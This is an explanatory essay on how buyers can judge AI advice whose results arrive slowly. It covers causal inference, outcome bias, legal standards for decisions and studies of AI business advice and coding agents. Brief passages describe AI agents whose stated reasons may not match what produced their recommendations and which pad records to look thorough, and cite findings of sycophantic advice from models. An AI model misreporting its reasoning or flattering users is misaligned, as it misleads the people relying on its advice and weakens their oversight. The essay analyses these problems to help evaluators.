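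The pooled decisions also have to be similar. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) acknowledges that any grouping of experiments, even within one company, is easy to criticise because another grouping might be more realistic. Advice that raises profit by 6% at half the chains and lowers it by 2% at the other half still raises it by 2% on average. The pooled result would then seem to support the advice for every chain, including those it harms.

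Finally, the model has to stay the same while the results come in. If developers replace it after six months, collecting 100 buyer-years takes 200 buyers, all starting at once. Pooling reduces noise but doesn't make slow results arrive sooner. Retail pricing is probably the best case, because thousands of shops make similar decisions and see the effects within weeks. The research team could pool results with other teams, but their projects would differ in field, cost and length, and they would have no common unit like profit for adding up the results.

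## Why one result does not show whether a decision was right

Pooling helps only if each buyer can tell how much difference its own decision made, and a single buyer usually can't, because it doesn't see what would have happened if it had decided differently.

### Two possible results, only one of them visible

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, put this into a notation that he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a unit u, which could be a patient, a pupil or a chain of shops, and two treatments, t and c. Its potential outcomes are Yt(u) if it gets t and Yc(u) if it gets c, and the effect of t is:

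effect = Yt(u) − Yc(u)

When a unit gets treatment t, nobody can see what its result would have been under the alternative c, so nobody can observe the effect of t on that unit. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He also stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Before the shop chain can ask whether the agent's prices helped, it must decide whether to compare them with last year's prices or with the prices a human consultant would have set.

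Suppose the chain adopts the agent's prices and its revenue rises 8% over the next year.

| Growth with the advice (seen) | Growth without it (unseen) | What else happened that year | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3% | Shoppers had little more to spend | Helped, by 5 points |
| 8% | 8% | Food prices rose at every retailer | None |
| 8% | 12% | A rival closed many of its shops nearby | Harmed, by 4 points |

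The chain's accounts show the same 8% in all three cases, so a director who takes the good year as proof of good advice is assuming that the first row, or something like it, is true.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. The first, which he calls the scientific solution, assumes that some other observation can stand in for the missing one. When someone flicks a switch and the light comes on, people credit the switch because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. They would be less sure if the light had been flickering on its own. Any before-and-after comparison needs this kind of assumption, which Holland calls temporal stability. It means that the result under c does not depend on when the unit gets c. Revenue in food retail doesn't meet this condition, because inflation and competitors change every year. The chain could bring back the old prices to check, but by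 then its customers may be used to cheap milk and react differently.

The second way, the statistical solution, is to estimate the average effect over many units, some of which get t and others c, instead of the effect on a single unit. The chain can do this with its 200 shops, although 200 is too few to detect a 2% gain. The payments company and the research team have one unit each. They can try to reconstruct the missing result afterwards with methods such as synthetic control or process tracing, but these need their own assumptions.

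### How little one success proves

Suppose a buyer could somehow see both potential outcomes and so knew for certain whether each piece of advice had beaten the alternative. Luck would still make it hard to judge the adviser. Say sound advice succeeds 60% of the time and poor advice 40%, and that the buyer begins by thinking its agent equally likely to be a sound or a poor adviser. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds by the chance of that result from a sound adviser divided by its chance from a poor one. A success multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and a failure divides them by the same number. Only the surplus of successes over failures matters:

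odds that the adviser is sound = 1.5^(successes − failures)

One success moves the buyer from even odds to 60:40 that the adviser is sound. To be 95% sure, the buyer needs odds of 19 to 1. Seven more successes than failures gives about 17 to 1, and eight more gives about 26 to 1, so the buyer needs eight more. A sound adviser gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 successes over failures per decision, so reaching eight takes about 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 decisions. About one poor adviser in 26 would also eventually reach eight by luck.

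If each decision has to wait for the result of the last, the delays add up. A research team that lets an agent choose one eighteen-month project after another would need 60 years to complete forty of them, even if each project's worth were clear on the day it ended. The wait depends heavily on how far apart sound and poor advisers are:

| Success rate, sound and poor adviser | Belief after one success | Surplus needed for 95% | Decisions needed by a sound adviser, on average | Time at 18 months each |
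|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 55% | 15 | 150 | 225 years |
| 60% and 40% | 60% | 8 | 40 | 60 years |
| 70% and 30% | 70% | 4 | 10 | 15 years |
| 80% and 20% | 80% | 3 | 5 | 7.5 years |

A company could shorten the wait by starting one decision a month without waiting for earlier results, and would then have its fortieth result after 57 months. But it would need forty similar decisions to make, and the same agent would have to advise on all of them over more than three years. Developers replace their models much sooner than that.

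Luck is even harder to rule out when the buyer can't see what the alternative would have produced. If having to guess makes the buyer misjudge one result in five, a sound adviser will seem to succeed 56% of the time and a poor one 44%. The buyer now needs to see thirteen more apparent successes than failures, which takes a sound adviser about 108 decisions on average.

The reasoning so far counts successes and failures but ignores their size. A payments system that loses customers' money in its first week is much stronger evidence of a bad decision than one missed target, because a sound design would almost never fail that way. A disaster can therefore quickly show that a decision was wrong, but most strategy advice leads to less clear results.

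### People judge by the result anyway

Buyers may reward an adviser for a lucky result even when they know luck played a part. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for this bias in five experiments. They gave people everything the decision maker had known, including the probabilities, so the result gave no further evidence of how good the decision was.

In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, successes scored 0.70 higher than failures.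 Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven also rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

In a medical case, raters might suspect that the physician knew more than the description said. The third experiment ruled this out by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters gave a man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 a score of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, raters learned what the gamble would have paid, and gave him 15.1 if it would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Learning the other potential outcome didn't make raters fairer, because they judged him by that result too.

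The fifth experiment comes closest to the choice of whether to keep using an agent. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose card decks for both of them, where a red card won each of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the even one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has more black cards than red, and less sense after a red card. But when the classmate switched after a red card and won both times, 13 of 29 students became more willing to hand over the next choices and one became less willing. When the classmate switched after a black card and lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

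The 1988 participants were small groups of students at one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), showing each person only one ending. Decisions that ended well scored 1.78 on average, and identical decisions that ended badly scored 0.68. The effect was larger than in 1988, but the two effects can't be compared directly because the 1988 students rated both endings and some repeated their earlier answer.

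The replication also complicates the idea that people break their own rule when they judge a decision by its outcome. Only 44 participants thought that outcomes should not count. They still rated the successes higher (1.71 against 0.96), but most of the others believed that the outcome was relevant. No group judged the decision without hearing how it ended, so the study can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. It also covers only one medical scenario. Outside medicine, Aiyer and colleagues cite one study in which random investment results changed people's trust in financial agents, and another in which basketball coaches tended to revise their strategy after narrow, uninformative losses.

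At the rates used above, buyers who drop every agent whose first piece of advice fails will lose 40% of the sound agents and keep 40% of the poor ones. They will also teach developers that cautious advice is safer to sell.

Baron and Hershey think outcomes are sometimes relevant. People can learn about the odds from the results of a sequence of similar decisions. When evaluators have no better information, a result can also be a clue to what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead them about it.

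### Judging the decision by what was known at the time

Courts face the same problem when shareholders sue over a decision that lost money, and American law mostly deals with it by looking at how the directors decided. *The Delaware Way*, the state of Delaware's guide to its corporate law, calls the business judgment rule the centrepiece of that law. Under this rule, if most of the directors have no conflict of interest and they act carefully and in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turns out to have been unwise. To judge whether they were careful, courts consider how much time the directors had, what information they reviewed and how critically, and whether they sought expert advice.

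The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark Intern. Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) holds that directors are not liable for a decision merely because a judge thinks it "stupid" or even "irrational", if they reached it by a rational process or in a good-faith effort to serve the company. The court reasoned that judges and juries are badly equipped to second-guess business decisions, and that directors who feared personal liability would choose less risky projects, even though investors who spread their money over many companies can bear the risk.

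The law on trustees, who manage money for other people, follows the same principle. According to Financial History (2024), nearly all 50 American states had adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act by the end of 2023. Under New Hampshire's version, the New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance*, compliance depends on the trustee's conduct in the circumstances of the time, not on hindsight or investment returns. Doing worse than a stock index does not by itself mean that a trustee did anything wrong.

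This approach appeals to buyers of slow work mainly because they don't have to wait for the result. On delivery day, the payments company can ask whether the agent considered a second currency, compared more than one design and tested its assumptions about the number of transfers. During training, AI developers can similarly reward the steps a model takes instead of the eventual result.

The legal standards, however, determine only whether someone should have to pay for a loss. The Caremark court accepted that a director who tries hard but has poor judgment has done his duty, and it told disappointed shareholders that they should have elected somebody else. Like those shareholders, the buyer of an agent's advice has to choose whom to rely on next time, so it needs to know how good the agent's judgment was.

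### When the adviser writes the record

A review of the process also depends on a truthful record of what people knew, and the adviser often supplied most of that record. *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (Valihura, 2015), a Delaware Supreme Court opinion, describes a case where this went badly. Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, hired the investment bank RBC as its main adviser on a possible sale. RBC's bankers wrote in internal emails that leading the sale would help the bank win fees from private equity firms bidding for the parent company of Rural/Metro's main rival. When the directors' committee doubted the offer for Rural/Metro, RBC lowered its valuation of the company, according to Quimbee's case summary, *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis*.

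The Supreme Court upheld a ruling that made RBC pay $75.8 million, 83% of the shareholders' total loss. The court said RBC had created an "informational vacuum", as quoted in the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (2016). The directors had also breached their duty of care, since Delaware expects directors to examine critically what they receive. But anyone who read only the papers RBC prepared for the directors would have seen a valuation that supported the sale.

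An AI agent doesn't earn fees from the other side, but it can leave the same kind of gap without any motive. The research team's agent compared five projects. If it missed a sixth or dropped it early, the memo won't show it, and a reviewer who checks the comparison will find it careful. The reasons an agent writes down may also differ from what produced its recommendation. An agent can add a long list of rejected alternatives to any memo with almost no effort, so a thorough-looking record is weaker evidence of careful work than it would be from a human adviser.

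A record that the adviser cannot edit afterwards is better evidence, and chat logs provide one. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) describes a case that the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in March 2026. Krafton had bought a video game studio and then tried to avoid paying its former owners an earnout of up to $250 million, which depended on the studio's later results. The court found that Krafton had broken the contract by dismissing three key executives without proper cause and taking control of the studio. Krafton's chief executive had used ChatGPT to work out the plan, and Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that such prompts can become evidence in court.

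Such a log records what the buyer asked and what the system answered at the time, so neither can later change the account to look better. It doesn't contain options the system never mentioned. Finding those requires a source the system didn't write, such as notes the buyer's staff made before reading the advice, or a second adviser's answer to the same question, given without seeing the first.

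## Studies that followed AI advice and AI-written code to later results

A buyer can see from a chat log how a decision was made, but needs later results to judge how it worked out. Several research groups have collected such results for work done with AI. They measured one outcome soon after delivery, such as how fast a developer finished or whether people took the advice, and another weeks or months later. Most studied small businesses, personal advice or software, where effects appear sooner than they would for strategy at a large company.

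### Business advice in Kenya

The closest match to the shop chain's problem is *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. One group could ask an AI mentor for advice over WhatsApp, and the other got a standard business guide (ICTworks, 2024). The mentor ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The trial lasted five months and measured each business's revenue and profit, which are much closer to what a buyer cares about than a rating of the advice.

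Otis and colleagues detected no average effect. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did just over 15% better with the mentor, but those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The gap between the two effects was 0.27 standard deviations.

Strong and weak owners asked the mentor similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. Someone reading all the chats on the day they took place would have found little to distinguish the owners who later gained from those who later lost. The effect of the advice depended on who received it, so a buyer can't learn that effect by inspecting the advice more closely.

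The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself. Otis and colleagues chose at random who got the mentor, but the owners decided which advice to follow, and those who chose well may have differed in other ways too. The lack of a detected average effect is also hard to interpret. By the sample size formula given earlier, a trial with 320 owners in each group can reliably detect only an average effect of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, although data from before the trial would improve on that somewhat. The trial compared the mentor with a printed guide, so it doesn't show how the mentor would have compared with a human consultant or a later model.

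### Personal advice, two weeks later

People follow AI advice readily, but this doesn't show that the advice is good. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 people, a representative sample of the British public. Participants talked for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and 75% of them later reported that they had followed its advice.

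Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* describes a study in which researchers asked people about their well-being right after a conversation with an AI and again two weeks later, when they also asked whether people had acted on its advice. Even for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, 60% said they had, but the advice did not lead to a lasting improvement in well-being.

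A developer who saw only the 75% would probably have counted the product a success. But the trial doesn't show that the advice was bad. People can start sleeping more or have an awkward conversation with a sister within two weeks, but they would need much longer to find out whether leaving a job was wise. People also reported their own behaviour, and some would have done the same thing without asking. A career decision might lower someone's well-being for a month or two and still be right.

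Other experiments help explain why people take advice before they know whether it works. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longer-running study of personalised AI models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly, so people do judge advice by the reasons offered for it. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that several language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, more often telling users what they wanted to hear. If users like and follow such advice more, then high ratings and high adoption rates are not good evidence that the advice helped.

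### Code that somebody else has to extend

Software offers more data because version-control systems record every change with its date, but most studies of AI coding tools stop at the early result. One study of 567 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of those generated by the coding agent Claude Code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure and points out that it doesn't show whether quality holds up over the following months.

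*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how writing code with an AI assistant affects the next developer who works on that code. In the first phase, volunteers added a feature to a recipe-search program written in Java, 39 of them with an AI assistant and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, and the most popular AI tools were GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. No participant handed the entire task to an autonomous agent.

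Developers who used AI had a 30.7% shorter median completion time, but the later result was much less clear. Developers who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, against 173 minutes for those who extended code written without AI, though the confidence interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Test coverage, the share of the program that automatic tests run, was 70% in both groups. On CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has features known to make it hard to maintain, the averages were 8.49 and 8.44.

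Borg and colleagues planned for 128 developers in the second phase, but only 75 finished. That gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. They also ran a Bayesian analysis from different starting assumptions. The probability that code from habitual AI users was faster to extend was 76% under a neutral assumption and 38 or 39% under a sceptical one. The result depends so much on the starting assumption that the data haven't settled the question.

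Among developers who extended AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complicated part of the program worse, compared with 31% of those who extended code written without AI. The second group more often introduced a different weakness, so the overall scores were almost equal. One more round of changes would probably not be enough to show whether either weakness matters.

The comparison also mixes up the effect of the AI tool with differences between the people who used it. Borg and colleagues let participants in the first phase work the way they preferred, partly to avoid tempting anyone to cheat, and the AI group contained more Java beginners. They adjusted for skill and AI habits, but in the second phase they randomised only who received which code. About half of all participants took breaks, so many completion times are estimates the developers made afterwards.

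### Six months after adopting a coding agent

He and colleagues followed real projects for longer. They searched GitHub, the main site where developers share code, and found 806 projects with configuration files for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. These projects had a median of three contributors. They used the date the first such file appeared as the date of adoption. They then matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones without such files and compared how the two groups changed over the same months, using data from January 2024 to August 2025.

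He and colleagues found that in the first month after adoption, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have and made 55% more commits, the bundles of changes that developers save. In the second month, the increase in commits was 14.5%. After that, they found no significant gain in either measure. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30% and stayed up. Complexity, a measure of how hard code is to understand, rose by 42%, although they give 25% elsewhere in the paper.

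Much of the increase in warnings and complexity came from having more code. Once He and colleagues held project size constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and complexity was only about 9% higher than in comparable projects. A team that wrote the same amount of code by hand in the same time might have ended up with nearly as many warnings. The early gain in output therefore caused part of the later trouble, because somebody has to maintain the added code.

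He and colleagues also estimated that higher complexity slows later work. But complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel the speed that Cursor added, and it rose by less than half. They think the speed gain faded because many developers were enthusiastic at first, became frustrated when the tool failed on harder problems, and used it less. The gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, which fits this explanation.

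If developers dropped the tool, the lost speed mostly reflects how people used it, and a company that required its staff to keep using it might see a different result. The data can't show how much anyone used Cursor after adding the file, or which language model it ran on. Some of the comparison projects were probably using other AI tools. Warnings and complexity are only indirect measures of the work maintainers will eventually have to do, and He and colleagues note that complexity measures were designed for code written by people.

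### Agents that have to live with their own architecture

In both of those studies, people were still writing or directing much of the code. The payments company's question is whether an agent can choose a structure that will accommodate a second currency eighteen months later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar problem. An agent writes a program from a description, then has to extend it several times as new requirements arrive. The descriptions say what the program should do and leave its internal structure to the agent. The agent doesn't know which requirements will come next, and it gets no record of its earlier reasoning, only its code.

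In one of the 36 problems, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python code. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, then searches by grammatical structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent will have to rewrite most of the program if it wrote Python's rules into every part of the first version, and much less if it kept the language-specific part separate.

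Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest of which were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026 and since succeeded. No model passed every test at every step of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 29 of the 196 steps (14.8%). This measure is strict, because one early mistake can make every later step fail. On the tests of core features, a less strict measure, the average success rate fell from 64.6% at the first step to 35.5% at the last.

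The programs' structure also got worse. Orlanski and colleagues define *erosion* as the share of a program's complexity found in its most complicated functions. A program with high erosion has a few sprawling functions that every change has to touch. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts, and the average number of complicated functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In 473 GitHub programs, mostly maintained by people, erosion was half as high on average and rose in 53% of cases.

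Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 passed 9.2%, 9.7% and 8.2% of steps, and erosion rose slightly with each version. OpenAI's models improved, from 9.7% for GPT-5.2 Codex to 14.8% for GPT-5.5.

An instruction to avoid common bad habits made the code cleaner but not more successful. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average of 0.34, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A company that used clean structure to predict whether a program would survive later changes would have picked the wrong version here. The tests may have been too few to show the benefit of clean code, which might appear only after dozens of changes.

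With GPT-5.5, the benchmark's later results arrive in under an hour, since each step took about six minutes and the longest problem has eight steps. Orlanski and colleagues can therefore test models while they are still current, which none of the other studies could do. The delay is short because the benchmark's designers wrote the future requirements in advance. The payments company can't do the same for its own system unless it can predict what it will need, in which case it would tell the agent.

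It is also hard to say how much of the decline comes from bad early decisions, because later steps may simply be harder. One test would be to give some agents a well-designed program at the third step and see whether they do better from there than agents that continue with their own code. Orlanski and colleagues kept each agent with its own code throughout, because replacing it would break the link between early choices and later trouble. They therefore measured how agents did with their own architecture, not how they would have done with a better one. Their human-written programs can't provide that comparison, since they solve other problems and most have had years of maintenance.

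The results of a second benchmark, Deng and colleagues' EvoClaw (2026), point in the same direction. Orlanski and colleagues report that agents in EvoClaw built on their own code across 98 milestones and that pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. The benchmark checks only whether the code works, not how it is structured.

### From code written to software used

Buyers of software want a product that people use, and working code is several steps short of that. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026 and measured output at each step. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The tools ranged from early autocomplete, which suggests the next line, to agents that work alone on an assigned task.

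| Measure | Output after adopting all the tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain from AI gets smaller at each step towards a release, a packaged version of a program that users can install. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review changes, combine them and decide what to launch. They estimate that extra AI-written code is a poor substitute for this human work, so even unlimited code would increase releases only up to a point.

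They then checked whether people used the resulting software on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, with sharp increases on two of the four platforms, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any platform. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

Demirer and colleagues suggest that the extra apps may be poor or that users may need longer than three months to find them, but their data can't separate these explanations. They also had no direct measure of quality, and their data leave out most software that companies build for their own use, such as payments systems. A company could gain a lot from that software. The match with a year earlier is not a randomised comparison, although they checked it in several ways, including a test on coding tools without AI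 that should have shown no effect.

### Where early and late results parted

Early measures of volume overstated what came later. Adopting Cursor increased the output of new code, but the increase was gone in two months, and nearly tripling commits led to only 30% more releases. AI tools produce lines and commits easily, so these numbers rose first and were the least informative. The early signs in the two advice trials were no more informative. Owners in Kenya who gained and owners who lost had received much the same advice, and most people in Britain followed their advice without feeling better for it.

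Early results matched later ones most closely when both measured quality. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, AI-assisted code scored about the same as code written without AI, both when it was new and after a second developer had changed it. The experiment covered only one small program and a few hours of further work.

| Study | AI tested | Time from early to later result |
|---|---|---|
| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | Up to five months |
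| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | Two weeks |
| Borg and colleagues | Assistants of late 2024 | About three months at most |
| He and colleagues | Cursor, 2024 to 2025, models unknown | Six months |
| Orlanski and colleagues | 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 (2026) | Minutes to hours |
| Demirer and colleagues | Several generations, 2022 to 2026 | Three months for app use |

The study of the newest models followed results for the shortest time, since developers replace models while slow results are still coming in. Hao He and colleagues stopped collecting data in August 2025 and published that November, more than a year after the first projects in their sample began using Cursor.

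These studies traced quality, profit or well-being for six months at most. The payments company will wait eighteen months for its second currency, and the research team will wait as long for its project to end. Code written by a model released in 2026 can't have an eighteen-month history until mid-2027 at the earliest.

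## Estimating afterwards what would have happened otherwise

When late results arrive, the buyer still has to estimate what would have happened under another decision. Suppose the shop chain introduced the agent's prices in all 200 shops on the same day, which left it no shops for comparison. An analyst then has to treat the whole chain as one case and estimate what its sales would have been under the old prices. The simplest method uses only the chain's past sales, and better ones also use figures from other businesses. The payments company has no comparable figures, so it has to rely on documents and the memories of its staff.

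### Extending the chain's own trend

In an interrupted time series, the analyst fits a trend to the results before a decision, extends it past the decision, and subtracts it from the actual results. Suppose weekly sales per shop averaged £92,000, £96,000 and £100,000 in the three years before the new prices and £108,000 in the year after. A straight line through the first three figures reaches £104,000 in the fourth year, so the estimated gain is £4,000 a week, half the actual rise.

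Like any before-and-after comparison, this one counts the effects of anything else that began at about the same time, such as a rival closing its shops nearby, as effects of the decision. A longer sales history would make the line more precise, but it couldn't show how much of the change in sales came from the closures.

Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, considers such methods effective for large effects that appear quickly. Over longer periods, other shocks become hard to separate from the effect. The method also has trouble with gradual or delayed effects, because the analyst is looking for a break at a known date. New prices might produce such a break within weeks, but a bad choice of architecture would raise maintenance costs a little each month, and a graph of those costs would not show when the company made the choice.

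### Adding series that the decision did not affect

Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, describe a method developed at Google that also uses other series, such as sales in another region or web searches about the industry. The model has this form:

result = drifting level + seasonal pattern + (weights × control series) + noise

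The analyst fits the model to the period before the decision. The level can drift from day to day, which lets the model follow slow changes that the controls miss. The model assigns each control some probability of having no influence and averages over the possible combinations, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one set of controls.

The model uses the actual values of the controls after the decision to predict what the result would have been without it. If food prices rise everywhere, sales in the control series rise, and so does the prediction. The model repeats the prediction thousands of times with slightly different parameters, and subtracting the predictions from the actual result gives a range of estimates for the effect.

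The controls can't correct for an event that affects only the buyer. In Brodersen and colleagues' data on an advertising campaign, visits to the advertiser's website jumped in the second week before the campaign, both in regions that later got the adverts and in regions that didn't. Searches about the industry did not predict the jump. If it had come during the campaign, a model using only those searches would have counted it as an effect of the adverts.

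The estimates also get less certain with time. In one simulated example from the paper, the intervention had a real effect and the model estimated it well, but after about five months the interval for the total effect included zero. Waiting longer gives a slow effect time to appear, but it also makes the prediction of what would have happened without the decision less reliable.

Small effects are hard to detect even within six months. Brodersen and colleagues simulated 256 datasets for each of several effect sizes. The model missed a lift of 1% or less about 90% of the time and usually detected one of 25%. In another simulation, they tripled the random drift 90 days after the campaign began, and the estimates became much less accurate. The model allows for drift but assumes that its typical size stays the same, which might not hold for retail sales after a sudden economic shock.

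### Building a stand-in from other chains

Abadie and his colleagues developed the synthetic control method to study decisions by a single region or country. The analyst collects a *donor pool* of similar units that did not make the decision, and builds a weighted average that behaves like the treated unit before the decision. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to one:

estimated effect = treated unit's result − (weight A × donor A + weight B × donor B + …)

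Here are the chain's sales again, with three other chains as donors:

| Weekly sales per shop (£ thousand) | Weight | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (new prices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 0.5 | 90 | 94 | 98 | 103 |
| Donor B | 0.3 | 100 | 104 | 110 | 119 |
| Donor C | 0.2 | 85 | 89 | 90 | 99 |
| Synthetic chain | | 92 | 96 | 100 | 107 |
| The chain | | 92 | 96 | 100 | 108 |
| Difference | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

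The weights come only from years 1 to 3, and the estimate comes from year 4. The gain is now £1,000 a week per shop instead of £4,000, because the donors also had an unusually good year.

Real data never fit this neatly, and three years would be far too few, because over a short period the weights can match the chain's past by luck. A larger donor pool makes this more likely. Abadie says a synthetic control is credible if it tracks the treated unit over a long period, and he advises against using the method if the fit is poor.

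His main example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on income per head in West Germany. The synthetic version is 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. It follows West German income closely from 1960 to 1990, while a simple average of the 16 countries in the donor pool does not. After 1990, West Germany falls behind the synthetic version.

Abadie describes two checks on this estimate. He moved the date of reunification back to 1980 and recalculated, and the synthetic version still tracked West Germany until about 1990, when the gap opened. He also removed each of the five countries in turn, and the estimated effect stayed negative.

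The shop chain's estimate fails the second check. Without donor A, the best fit is about 48% donor B and 52% donor C, and it comes within £400 of the chain's sales in each of the first three years. But it predicts about £108,650 for year 4, so the estimated gain of £1,000 becomes a loss of about £650. The earlier years don't show which estimate is better.

### Placebo tests

To judge whether a gap is unusually large, the analyst pretends that each donor in turn made the decision and builds a synthetic version of it from the other units. Since the donors made no such decision, these placebo gaps show how far a unit can stray from its synthetic version for other reasons. Some donors fit badly even before the decision date, so the test uses a ratio for each unit, the typical gap after that date divided by the typical gap before it. The p-value is then:

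p = number of units whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's ÷ (J + 1)

J is the number of donors, and the added 1 is the treated unit. The count always includes the treated unit, so p can never be lower than 1/(J + 1). With three donors the minimum is 0.25. With 19 it is 0.05, the usual threshold, and the chain reaches it only if its ratio is larger than every donor's. If one donor has a larger ratio, p rises to 0.10. Even the German reunification study could not reach 0.05 by this test, because its 16 donors give a minimum of 1/17, or 0.059.

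A buyer may struggle to find 19 similar companies, and even with that many donors, the test would usually miss a small gain. Suppose the gap between a chain and its synthetic version typically varies by 3% of sales for reasons unrelated to advice. If the gaps follow a normal distribution and the test looks only for gains, a chain with a true gain of 2% would rank first among the 20 only about 15% of the time. It would need a gain of about 8% to rank first 80% of the time.

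Interpreting the p-value also requires assuming that any of the units could equally well have made the decision. Abadie acknowledges that this is often hard to picture, and asks of German reunification, "France would reunify with whom?" It is easier to imagine for pricing, since any chain could have hired the agent, although chains with falling sales may be more likely to do so.

### Process tracing when there are no donors

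The payments company can't build a synthetic control, because no group of similar companies publishes maintenance costs. It can still investigate how a particular result came about. Suppose adding the second currency took seven months instead of the planned three. Either the way the agent stored transfers caused the delay, or the company gave the project too few engineers.

Process tracing looks for evidence within a single case that would distinguish between competing explanations. According to the political scientist Mahoney, it can help establish that one event happened, that another followed, and that the first caused the second. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four kinds of test. An explanation has to pass a *hoop test* to survive, but passing gives it little support. Passing a *smoking-gun test* strongly supports an explanation, but failing one weakens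 it only slightly. A *doubly decisive test* supports one explanation and rules out the others, and a *straw-in-the-wind test* gives only weak evidence for or against an explanation.

Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, as each success or failure of an adviser did in the earlier example. Here the ratio is the chance of finding the evidence if the design caused the delay, divided by the chance of finding it if staffing did. The chances below are invented:

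| Test | What the investigator looks for | Chance if the design caused the delay | Chance if staffing did | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Engineers rewrote the transfer records during the project | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | A dated message says work has stopped because the records have no currency field | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.7 |
| Straw in the wind | Engineers complained about the design in a staff survey | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
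| Doubly decisive | Time sheets show that nearly all the extra hours went on the records | 90% | 3% | 30 | 0.1 |

If the investigator starts at even odds that the design caused the delay, the message alone raises the probability to 94%. If the investigator finds that nobody touched the transfer records, the probability falls to about 9%. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, doubly decisive evidence is rarely available in practice.

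Multiplying all four ratios would overstate the strength of the evidence, because the evidence behind them overlaps. An engineer who stopped work over a missing field would also have rewritten the records, so once the investigator has the message, the rewriting adds little further evidence.

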